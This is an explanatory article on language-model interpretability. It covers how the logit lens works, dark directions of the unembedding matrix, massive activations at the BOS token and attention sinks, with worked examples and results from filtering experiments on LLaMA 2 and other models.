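# Signals in language models that the logit lens cannot show: dark subspaces, massive activations and attention sinks

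## What does the logit lens show?

The logit lens translates a language model's intermediate computations into words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, reworks those lists through a few dozen layers, and then converts the last one into a score for every word that could come next. The lens applies that final conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer and shows which words score highest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and researchers who study the internals of neural networks now use it routinely because it needs no training and its output is plain words.

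A model's internal state can also contain signals that the logit lens misses because they hardly change any word's score. Some of these signals substantially affect what the model does next.

### The residual stream

Almost all current large language models are decoder-only transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the first state of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Much of the research on this topic has used LLaMA 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. It has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and keeps a vector of 5,120 numbers at every position through its 40 layers.

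Each layer contains two blocks. An attention block fetches information from the positions so far, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. It computes another vector of the same length and adds it on:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the state at one position after l layers, and F_l is what the next layer adds. Strictly, a layer adds twice, first the attention output and then the MLP output, and the attention output also depends on the states at earlier positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers read from it through a linear projection and write to it by adding, while the stream itself does no processing. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes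 it.

The "norm" in the formula rescales the vector before a block reads it. RMSNorm, which LLaMA 2 uses, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). LLaMA 2 normalises only the copy that each block reads (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*). So nothing in the newer design keeps the stream itself small, and a block can write a very large vector into it.

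After the last layer comes one more normalisation, the *final normalisation*, and then the prediction:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The *unembedding matrix* W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's score, or *logit*. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because of the final normalisation, the prediction depends on the direction of the final state and practically not at all on its length. Doubling every number in the state leaves the probabilities practically unchanged.

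### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Attention is the only route by which information gets from one position to another. Each attention block has several heads working in parallel, 40 per layer in LLaMA 2 13B. A head uses learned matrices to turn the state at every position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. At position i, it compares its query with the keys of all positions j up to and including i:

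s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so no token can draw on text that follows it. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights a_ij. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, passes it through an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that two separable things happen here. Queries and keys settle *where* the head attends, while the value and output matrices settle *what* it moves.

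Softmax attention weights are always positive and must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Suppose a head copies names when a name is due, which is not the case at most positions. If 100 tokens are visible and all of them score equally, each gets a weight of 1%, and the head writes the average of 100 unrelated value vectors into the stream, which is noise. But if one token's key scores 10 points above the others, its weight is e^10 / (e^10 + 99), or more than 99%. If that token also has a very short value vector, the head adds next to nothing and is in effect switched off, even though its weights still sum to one.

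A large attention weight is poor evidence that a token contributes much. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a viewer for inspecting and editing hidden states, therefore weights each source token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector. Cancedda calls attention to a token that contributes little a "no-op", after the computer instruction that does nothing.

### How streaming models exposed the sinks

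Researchers found the trick in large models through an engineering failure. Xiao, Tian and colleagues wanted chatbots to run indefinitely (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so the store grows with the conversation. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. When they tried this with LLaMA 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with a window of 1,024, perplexity rose to 5,158. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on the true next token; a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40.

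Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of a book's opening words matters by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens, so the benefit of keeping the first tokens did not come from their meaning. Attention maps of the smaller LLaMA 2 7B also showed heads throughout the model, above the bottom two layers, putting heavy weight on the first token. Xiao and colleagues called tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning *attention sinks*. They explain the collapse by the softmax. The sink contributes a large part of the denominator, so when it drops out of the window, the weights on all the remaining tokens grow, and heads that had added little to the residual stream start adding more.

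Why the first tokens, though? Every later position can see them, which makes them the easiest tokens to train into this role.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 400,000 tokens of books, keeping the total window fixed (4,096 tokens for LLaMA 2 and 2,048 for the others) and varying how many first tokens it included:

| Model | Perplexity, no first tokens kept | First token kept | First four kept |
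|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia get worse without their first tokens, but they do not collapse. LLaMA 2 is the extreme case, and much of the later work studied that family. In all four models, restoring a single token recovers most of the lost performance.

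LLaMA 2's gain from keeping four first tokens is a little odd, because its tokeniser marks the start of a text with a special *BOS token* (beginning of sequence) that could serve as a single sink. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the training pipeline prevented this. It added the BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so the first position of a chunk usually held some arbitrary token. To test the idea, they trained models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated learnable token at the start of every sample. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only the dedicated token kept, while the ordinary model needed two first tokens to reach 18.05. Without the dedicated token, the first model's perplexity rose to 1,235, whereas the ordinary model's was 27.87 without any first tokens. These models are tiny, but the result fits the surplus-attention account well, since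 training with a consistent place for unneeded attention concentrates it there and leaves the model almost completely dependent on that place.

Cancedda found that when a prompt begins with the BOS token, as it ordinarily does, this token draws by far the most attention in LLaMA 2. Nothing precedes the token, and the mask hides everything after it, so its state at each layer is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the text. The way this state attracts so many heads involves extreme values in a few of its coordinates (*massive activations*).

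### Reading an unfinished state

The logit lens takes the state after some layer l and treats it as if it were the last:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The appendix of *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) compares the logit lens with the full computation. The model's final logits come from h_l plus everything the later layers add, and the lens omits those additions. Its output is therefore the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing to the residual stream, which is also how *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it.

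The logit lens is not guaranteed to produce anything sensible. A network could rotate its vectors into new coordinates at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then return gibberish. The lens works as often as it does because each layer only adds to the existing vector, which tends to keep the coordinates stable. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies the assumption that layers share coordinates as the technique's main limitation. Early layers break this assumption often enough that researchers have built the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which apply a correction for each layer.

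Users usually lay the results out as a grid, with one column per token, one row per layer, and the top-scoring word in each cell. One early readout came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, given part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor", then in later layers the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and finally a comma, though the real text continued with "billion". Much of the lens's appeal is that wrong guesses like these look like drafts.

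The same projection works on pieces of the state. Since the final state is a sum, the starting vector plus the output o_c of every component c, the logit of a token splits into a sum too. Write w_t for the token's row of W_U (with the learned factors of the normalisation folded in) and s for the root mean square that the final normalisation divides by:

logit_t = (w_t · h_0 + Σ_c w_t · o_c) / s

Each term is the direct contribution of one component to one word. This split is called *direct logit attribution*, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents as an extension of the logit lens to individual components. The divisor s depends on the whole state, so the split is exact only when s is fixed at its value from the actual run. The sum also holds only for logits, not probabilities, because the softmax is strongly nonlinear, as *IG-Lens* (2026) emphasises. For example, adding 2 to a single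 logit raises a word's probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 50% to 88%.

Researchers also project weights through W_U, which doesn't require running the model on any text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an MLP neuron whose projected output vector favours "press", "news" and "media". The natural inference is that the neuron handles journalism, and people have labelled thousands of neurons, heads and learned features this way.

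Researchers sometimes draw bolder inferences from whole states. In multilingual models, the survey reports, the lens shows words of the input language in the early layers, English words in the middle and words of the target language at the end. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that English serves as an internal pivot for reasoning. That seems a bit strong, because the lens can only output vocabulary tokens. A concept that belonged to no language would still have to appear as some word, quite likely an English one. *What do your logits know?* cites work in which lens projections revealed facts that the experimenters had instructed the model not to disclose. This use of the lens seems more secure, because the experimenters already knew what they were looking for.

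Zahedi and colleagues describe two mistakes that people can make when reading a grid of words. The first is to assume that a readable word plays a part in the computation. They tested this assumption on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", and read the hidden states with the Jacobian lens. The name of the US state was readable at two positions, but edits showed that the model used it at only one of them. The second mistake is to assume that any word the model uses will be readable.

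### A change that the lens cannot register

Two states with nearly identical logit lens readouts can lead to quite different computations. Suppose we add to a state h a vector e that W_U maps to almost nothing. Leaving the final normalisation aside, h and h + e have nearly the same logits, so the lens shows the same words for both. But the next layer applies its own query, key, value and MLP matrices to the residual stream, and those may respond strongly to e. Direct logit attribution has the same limitation, because it gives a component that writes e a score near zero even if many later heads depend on e.

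The residual stream has room for vectors like this. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them "free" for layers to store other information. Cancedda used the term *dark* for the directions to which the unembedding responds most weakly, which the lens is therefore most likely to miss. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) points out that this response is weak but not exactly zero. A model might leave these directions empty, or fill them with leftovers that no later layer reads. But if later layers use what is stored there, a readout can be right about the next word and still omit something the whole computation depends on. It remains to ask what trained models keep in these directions, and what happens to their predictions without it.

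## Which directions can the unembedding not show?

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) is a standard method for finding the vectors that a matrix maps to almost nothing. Applied to W_U, it ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. The dark directions are at the bottom of this ranking. The cutoff is a convention, and a few preparatory steps affect which directions fall below it.

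### Ranking the directions

Let d be the number of entries in the state and N the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so that W_U has N rows and d columns. The SVD writes it as a product of three matrices:

W_U = U S V^T

The columns v_1, ..., v_d of V are the *right singular vectors*. They are directions in the residual stream, each of length one and all perpendicular to each other. S is a diagonal matrix of *singular values*, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... ≥ σ_d ≥ 0. The columns u_1, ..., u_d of U are the *left singular vectors*, patterns over the vocabulary with one number per token. For a normalised state x, the logits are

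W_U x = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · x) u_i

For each i, the unembedding multiplies the component of x along v_i by σ_i and adds that much of the pattern u_i to the logits. A step of length one along v_i therefore moves the logits by σ_i u_i. Since u_i also has length one, a typical logit moves by about σ_i / √N.

The highest-ranked patterns are often readable. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the tokens with the highest entries in each u_i. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the top tokens in the first pattern are punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, they are English words printed with the long s, a letter that went out of use around 1800. Cancedda found that the first direction in LLaMA 2 mostly tracks token frequency.

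The dark subspace is the span of the v_i with the smallest singular values, by convention the last 5%, or 256 directions in LLaMA 2 13B. Cancedda calls it *U-dark*, with U for unembedding, to distinguish it from the dark subspace of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first vectors.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

A toy case shows how a large signal can almost disappear. Take three tokens and a state with three entries, (3, 0, 4), and leave the final normalisation aside:

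| Token | Row of W_U | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0.01) | 3.04 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| C | (−1, −1, 0) | −3 |

The singular values are about 1.73, 1 and 0.006, and the last right singular vector points within half a degree of the third coordinate axis, so the third coordinate is practically dark. It holds the state's largest entry but adds only 0.04 to one raw logit. Deleting it would lower A's probability from 95.2% to 95.0%, and a logit lens grid would show A either way.

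Researchers use two measures of how much of a state is dark. Cancedda's *U-dark ratio* divides the length of the dark component by the length of everything else, which gives 4/3, or about 1.33, in this example. The *dark matter ratio* (DMR), from *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, divides the length of the dark component by the length of the whole state, which gives 4/5, or 0.80. Either ratio can be computed from the other. If r is the U-dark ratio, the DMR is r / √(1 + r²), so a U-dark ratio of 0.75 corresponds to a DMR of 0.6.

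Both measures are above zero even for a state with no preference for dark directions. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly across directions, so the darkest 5% of directions hold about 5% of it. That gives a DMR of √0.05, about 0.22, and a U-dark ratio of √(0.05/0.95), about 0.23. Real states can have much higher values. On encyclopedia text from WikiText-2, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* measured an average dark share of 58% of the state's length in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, 5% of the directions therefore hold more than half of the squared length.

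### Preparing the matrix

Singular values measure how far a direction moves the raw logits, but a lens user wants to know whether it changes the probabilities. A direction can move the logits a long way without changing the probabilities. If W_U v has the same entry c for every token, adding v to the state raises every logit by c. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels. Yet v may have a large singular value. Raising all 32,000 of LLaMA 2's logits by 1 counts as a change of length √32,000, or about 179.

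Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, avoid this by centring the matrix. They subtract from each column of W_U its mean over the vocabulary. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and any direction that shifts all logits equally moves to the dark end of the ranking. They also identify neurons with little direct influence by the variance of their effect across tokens, which finds neurons that shift all logits equally as well as those that barely change them.

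In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and the Pythia family, the lens also cannot show the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) in the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes any component along this direction before the unembedding. Each attention and MLP block also reads the stream through its own LayerNorm, so the model cannot use this direction to pass information to later layers, unlike a dark direction, which later layers can read. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) removes the mean direction before decomposing the matrix, so that it does not appear as a spurious zero at the end of the spectrum. LLaMA and Qwen models, which use RMSNorm, have no such direction.

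The normalisation's learned factors, its *gains*, also affect the ranking. With γ for the list of gains and s for the divisor, and leaving out biases and mean subtraction, the logits are

W_U diag(γ) (h / s)

so what the logits respond to is the product W_U diag(γ) and not W_U alone. In the toy case, a gain of 100 on the third coordinate would turn its contribution of 0.04 into 4, and the dark coordinate would become the most important one. For this reason Cancedda, Stolfo and colleagues, and Xu all fold the gain into the matrix first, by multiplying each column by its factor. The model's output stays exactly the same.

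Miyashita decomposes the stored unembedding matrix without folding in the gain or centring. This is fine for listing which tokens go together, but the resulting directions belong to the state after the gain, and a very large first singular value may partly reflect a shift that all tokens share. The individual singular values are therefore not directly comparable with Cancedda's.

This preparation does not account for the divisor s. A large dark component increases s, which shrinks every logit, and some neurons change a model's confidence this way. The rankings here hold s fixed.

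### Where the spectrum drops

In GPT-2 Small, a sharp drop in the singular values of W_U marks the boundary of the dark region. Stolfo and colleagues found that the values fall close to zero around number 755 of 768. They call the span of the last dozen directions an *effective null space* because W_U maps these directions very near zero, rather than to exactly zero as in a true null space.

It is a bit odd that training produces directions the unembedding cannot show, since the model loses some of its capacity to tell predictions apart. Small models seem to have little of that capacity to spare. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) trained output matrices of restricted rank on the hidden states of larger models, and performance got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The rank of GPT-2 Small's output matrix is already below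 that, because its hidden states have only 768 dimensions.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that this space arises from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly zeroes part of the activations, which encourages redundant storage. They compared two versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in dropout. The unembedding of the version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. Evidence from one pair of models is suggestive at best, and they note that models trained without dropout may also have entropy neurons, which write into this space.

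LLaMA 2 13B has a differently shaped spectrum. Cancedda's plot shows one large singular value, then a long tail that declines only at the very end. The 7B and 70B models look similar. The 5% figure comes from dividing the ranked singular values into twenty equal bands and taking the last, not from a sharp drop at that point.

For models from 2025 and 2026, published spectra mostly cover the largest singular values. Miyashita gives the top twenty for three models. The first is 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so not every model has a single dominant value like LLaMA 2's. These twenty values do not reach the dark end of the spectrum, which in GPT-OSS-120B starts only after about position 2,700 of 2,880.

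*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* offers indirect evidence about the bottom. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark component makes up 58% of the final state's length and accounts for 25% of the logit vector's length. In Qwen3-8B, the figures are 77% and 11%. These averages suggest that a unit of the dark component moves the logits about a third as far as a unit of the rest in the Llama model and about a tenth as far in the Qwen model, so its effect is weak but not negligible. There may well be a narrower band inside the 5% where the response is close to zero, as in GPT-2, but an average over 205 directions cannot reveal it.

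Cut-offs differ accordingly:

| Study | Model | Directions counted | Share of all directions | DMR of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | LLaMA 2 13B | 256 of 5,120 | 5% | 0.22 |
| *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | 205 of 4,096 | 5% | 0.22 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 768 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | 40 of 4,096 | 1% | 0.10 |

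As the last column shows, a DMR means little without its cut-off, because a value of 0.2 is slightly below chance for Cancedda's band but twice the chance level for the narrow band in LLaMA 2 7B. The cut-off also determines which kind of direction a finding is about. In GPT-2 Small, a 5% cut-off would include 38 directions, but about 25 of them lie above the drop and reach the logits in the ordinary way. A result about the effective null space therefore may not hold for the dark subspace, or vice versa. A wider band captures more of any signal present but also includes more visible directions. When *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* used the DMR to detect unfaithful answers, 8 directions were sometimes too few and 10% of all directions could be too many, while 1.5 to 3% was a safe choice.

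### Small on average, but not for the leading tokens

The square of σ_i is the sum of the squared responses of *all* tokens to v_i. At any point in a text, nearly all of them are implausible, and changes in their logits hardly affect the prediction. A direction can therefore have a small singular value and still separate the logits of the two most plausible tokens.

The toy vocabulary also shows this if the state is changed to (3, 3.02, 4). A then has a logit of 3.04 and B has 3.02, so A leads. Without the third entry, A's logit drops to 3.00 and B leads. The third entry's contribution of 0.04, which was negligible before, now determines which word appears in the grid.

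Xu tested whether anything like this happens in ten real models: seven Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu gave each model passages of 128 tokens, took the final state at the last token, and replaced its component in the bottom 5% of directions with the average component from other passages. For comparison, Xu did the same in random subspaces with equally many directions and rescaled each change to the same length. Changes in the bottom 5% moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from the small singular values. But in every model they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss on the true next token several times as much.

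The two measurements disagree because they weight tokens differently. Write δ_t for the change in token t's logit and p_t for its probability. The squared distance D that the centred logits move, and a quantity F that approximates the change in the predicted distribution when the logits move only a little, are sums over the same pairs of tokens:

D = (1/N) Σ (δ_t − δ_t')²

2F = Σ p_t p_t' (δ_t − δ_t')²

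D weights every pair of tokens equally, while F gives a pair weight only to the extent that both tokens are likely. In Xu's example, a model reading a sentence about pouring milk splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two unlikely tokens gives the same D but an F of almost zero.

If this explanation is right, the rows of W_U for the two leading tokens should differ more than usual along dark directions, and they do. The bottom band makes up 5% of the directions but holds several times that share of the difference's squared length. Most of this excess is common to frequent tokens in general, and a smaller part is specific to the candidates in a given context. Xu also raised the softmax temperature, which spreads the probability over more tokens. The bottom band's extra effect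 then faded, and at high temperatures the band mattered less than random directions.

The effect varies a lot between passages. Removing the bottom band changed the prediction more than removing random directions did in only 47 to 68% of passages, depending on the model, and the most affected tenth of passages accounts for most of the extra loss. So for many predictions, the dark component of the final state has little direct influence. Xu also revisited HARP, a method whose published evaluation had found that a similar removal barely changed the ranking of the top tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, that removal changed the top token more often than random removals of equal length did.

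This shows that a dark component can still affect the output, at least in the final state. Xu did not test earlier layers, where a component can also affect the output through the computation that follows.

### What exact logits reveal

Strictly speaking, the unembedding need not hide any direction at all. LLaMA 2 13B computes 32,000 logits from 5,120 numbers, so there are far more equations than unknowns. If no singular value is exactly zero, W_U has *full column rank*. Two different normalised states then always have different logits, and the following formula recovers the state x from its logits z:

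x = Σ_i ((u_i · z) / σ_i) v_i

In the toy case, B's logit of 0 gives a second entry of 0, and C's logit of −3 then gives a first entry of 3. The first entry accounts for 3 of A's logit of 3.04. The remaining 0.04 is 0.01 times the third entry, so the third entry is 4. But someone who rounds the logits to one decimal place reads 3.0 for A and concludes that the third entry is 0.

The formula divides by σ_i, so it magnifies any error in the logits most along the dark directions. In the effective null space of GPT-2 Small, where σ_i is close to zero, recovery is probably impossible in practice. Many models also introduce rounding error because they run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent a logit near 20 only in steps of 0.125.

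Probabilities work nearly as well as logits. They don't show whether all the logits have shifted by the same amount, but subtracting one reference token's log-probability from all the others cancels that shift. This requires one extra token, so the toy vocabulary would need a fourth, but real vocabularies have more than enough. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this subtraction to recover a model's final hidden state from its output, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix. Recovery would be incomplete if the chosen tokens' rows didn't cover every direction, but the paper reports that this is easy to avoid.

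The same matrix has a different limitation, the *softmax bottleneck*, which can cause confusion here. Because d is much smaller than N, a model cannot produce every possible list of logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this also hampers training, because the correction signal passes backwards from N dimensions to at most d and most of it is lost. The bottleneck limits what the model can express and learn, but it does not prevent anyone from recovering the state from a complete and exact set of logits.

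All this applies to the logit lens at any layer, because it uses the same unembedding matrix. The lens's full output determines the intermediate state, except for the state's length and the mean that LayerNorm removes. The user loses any other information by looking only at the top few tokens and at probabilities rounded to two or three digits.

*What do your logits know?* measures how much information this kind of truncation loses. Three models that accept images were shown pictures and asked whether some object was present, and simple classifiers were trained to recover other facts about the picture from the model's hidden states or its output. The classifiers recovered nearly everything from the hidden states with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects the question did not concern. They recovered mostly things that affected the answer, such as how much noise had been added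 to the picture, from the top two logits, which were in effect "yes" and "no". Given more of the final logits, they also recovered details the question never mentioned. After a question about a blue sphere, for example, they could tell its size and material and, to some degree, what else was in the picture. The experiments did not separate dark directions from visible ones, so they show how much information is lost in general by reading only a few tokens, but not how much of it was in dark directions.

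## What happens when the dark subspace is removed?

Removing the dark subspace after an early layer of LLaMA 2 ruins the model's predictions, even when it is removed only at the BOS token. Cancedda found this in his 2024 study of the 7B, 13B and 70B models. He had instead expected that models use dark directions to hold long-range features. Suppose a model needs to carry the information that a text is a legal contract across a few hundred tokens. If it stored this in directions to which the unembedding responds strongly, the signal would make some words more likely and others less likely at every position, whether or not they fitted there. In dark directions, the signal could stay in the residual stream without disturbing the next prediction.

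### Can the layers use these directions?

Cancedda started with the weights. For every matrix that reads from the residual stream, he measured how strongly it responds to each right singular vector of W_U. For every matrix that writes to the stream, he measured how strongly it can write along that vector. The profiles differ a great deal. Some attention heads in the 70B model can write into the dark subspace, and so can the MLP at layer 0 of the 13B model. (He counts layers from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth.)

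But a component may write to the dark end because its output is useless. Training could have diverted that output to where it harms the logits least. If so, deleting everything dark should not make the model worse, and he tested this prediction.

He numbered the 20 equal bands of W_U's right singular vectors from the largest singular values (band 1) to the smallest (band 20, the dark subspace), and did the same for the embedding matrix. A *spectral filter* keeps the part of a vector that lies in some of these bands and deletes the rest:

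| Filter | Keeps | Deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Bands 1 to k of one matrix | All darker bands |
| Doubly dark | Everything else | The part that is dark to both matrices |
| Sink-preserving | Bands 1 to k of W_U, and band 20 | The bands in between |
| Random | A random set of directions | The remaining random directions |

The doubly dark filter computes h − P_U P_E h, where P_E and P_U project onto the darkest 20 − k bands of the embedding and unembedding matrices. It removes less than a head filter with the same k because it subtracts only the part of h that survives both projections. The random filter is the control, used to measure how much harm comes from removing the same number of random directions.

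Cancedda tested the filters on 405 English prompts from a web crawl, containing 13,268 tokens. He applied a filter in one place at a time, either to the output of a single MLP or to the whole residual stream after a single layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. He measured the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), the average loss on the true next token. The unfiltered 13B model had an NLL of 2.47.

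### One MLP and one token

In the 13B model, filtering the MLPs at layers 0 and 3 did far more harm than filtering any other. With a head filter on the layer 3 MLP's output, the loss stayed high until the last 5% of directions were restored, whichever of the two matrices defined the bands. The doubly dark filter also did more harm than the random one at every setting. If this MLP had worked mainly through visible directions, the loss would have recovered gradually as the bands were restored.

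A component's weights can be a poor guide to its role. The MLP at layer 0 can write strongly into the dark subspace of W_U, but the filters suggest that most of its useful output goes elsewhere. When the bands of W_U were added back, the loss fell steadily once about 40% of the directions were restored, and the doubly dark filter did about as much harm as the random one. The MLP depends instead on the dark end of the *embedding* matrix, and the loss stayed around 9 until about 90% of the embedding directions were restored. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4.

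Filtering the whole residual stream gave the same result. Even a mild filter after layer 3 raised the loss significantly. Deleting the doubly dark part did more harm than deleting random directions, up to a layer somewhere between 20 and 25.

To find out what the layer 3 MLP writes, Cancedda tracked the length of the BOS state through the 13B model, separating the state's dark part from the rest. The first few layers process the token in the ordinary way. The MLP at layer 3 then adds a very long vector that is almost entirely dark. This vector persists until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads together erase it and write the model's prediction for the first token of a text. This removal is necessary because the model makes a prediction at the BOS position too. If the vector remained, the final normalisation would divide the whole state by a very large number, and the visible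 part would produce nearly equal logits for all tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) almost certainly found the same vector in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, where they looked for extreme individual values in the hidden states. These values appear abruptly at layer 4 in the 13B model and layer 2 in the 7B model. Cancedda located the responsible MLPs at layers 3 and 1 respectively, which are the same layers if Sun and colleagues count from one and Cancedda from zero. In the 13B model, the extreme values occur only at the first token, in two fixed coordinates. Setting these two values to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729.

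The vector's size also complicates the comparison with random directions. If 99% of the squared length of the BOS state is dark, deleting the 256 dark directions removes that 99% and turns the state by 84 degrees. Deleting 256 random directions removes only about 5% and turns it by about 13 degrees. The next block normalises its input, which magnifies the small remainder left by the dark filter about tenfold. Because the random filter changes the state much less, the comparison shows that the dark band contains something the model depends on, but not that dark signals matter more than other signals of the same length.

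### The swap experiment

The filters delete dark components at all positions at once, so the loss might rise either because the model has lost the vector at BOS or because the other tokens have lost information about the text, as Cancedda originally guessed. To distinguish these explanations, he swapped the dark components between prompts.

One experiment swaps the dark part of the state between two prompts instead of deleting it. It runs the model on a prompt about bears and a prompt about reptiles, and pauses both after the same layer. A filter splits the state at each token position into a visible part and a dark part, and the prompts exchange dark parts position by position. For example, the bear prompt's seventh token keeps its own visible part and receives the dark part from the reptile prompt's seventh token. The model then runs through its remaining layers.

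The exchange changes nothing at the BOS position, because the BOS state at each layer is the same for every prompt. At every other position, the dark component now comes from a different text.

If dark components mainly carried long-range features, this ought to be at least as harmful as deleting them, since the model now receives features of the wrong document. But in the 13B model, the sharp drop in loss on restoring the last 5% of directions disappeared. Giving those positions back their own dark components no longer made a sudden difference. Cancedda then did the reverse, filtering only the BOS state and leaving all other positions alone, and the sharp drop was clearly visible again:

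| Treatment of the filtered components | BOS state | Other states | Sharp drop in loss when the last 5% returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted at every position | Changed | Changed | Yes |
| Exchanged between prompts | Unchanged | Changed | No |
| Deleted at BOS only | Changed | Unchanged | Yes |

Since the BOS state contains no information about the text, it cannot store long-range features. It can still affect later tokens by attracting their attention. Cancedda therefore concluded that the main function of the dark subspace is to make the attention sink possible. Without the dark vector, surplus attention would go to ordinary tokens, much as it did when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the window.

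Unlike deletion, the swap leaves BOS intact and gives every other token a realistic dark component of roughly the usual size. Ordinary tokens may therefore still need some dark component, even if its exact content hardly matters for the loss. Deleting the dark part everywhere except at BOS would settle this, but the tests do not include it. The BOS-only filter shows that losing the vector at BOS is enough to cause the damage, but not that the same removal at other positions would be harmless.

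The link to attention is also partly an inference, because these experiments measure the loss under each filter, not changes in the attention weights. Other work supports the link without using filters. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a model whose training texts always began with a BOS token. Running it without the token reduced the paper's measure of sink strength from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS token kept its sink when the token was missing, and its loss was 2.70. Losing the sink therefore coincided with a higher loss, although text without a BOS token was also unfamiliar input for the first model, which may have contributed to the increase.

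It is less clear why the sink vector should be dark. Cancedda's explanation is that whatever a head brings in from the sink should interfere as little as possible with predicting the next token. But the head passes the BOS state through its value and output matrices, which can turn a dark input into a visible output or the other way round. A dark state at BOS is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmless contribution at other positions.

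### Removing other directions but keeping the sink

If the dark band matters mainly because of the sink, the model should still work after losing other directions, as long as this band stays. Cancedda tested this with the sink-preserving filter. In one example, he kept bands 1 to 14 and band 20 after layer 12 of the 13B model, which deleted 1,280 of the 5,120 directions. The NLL rose from 2.47 to 2.74 (perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5), so the deleted directions did contribute to the model's predictions. The model remained usable, though, while much smaller deletions that included the dark band could make it unusable. He repeated the experiment on the 7B and 70B models, and on the 13B model with 117 samples of program code (14,641 tokens).

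The two filters affect generated text differently. For one prompt, which advertised flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska, each filter removed 10% of directions after layer 3 of the 13B model. The model produced fragments and numbers such as "the 15, the 16, the 15, the 17" with the doubly dark filter, but a fluent paragraph about the weight of male and female grizzlies with the sink-preserving filter. Across the layers, text stayed coherent when the sink-preserving filter removed 10 to 20% of directions, though it was not always accurate. Another sample described the tuatara, a lizard-like animal from New Zealand, as one of the largest reptiles in the world.

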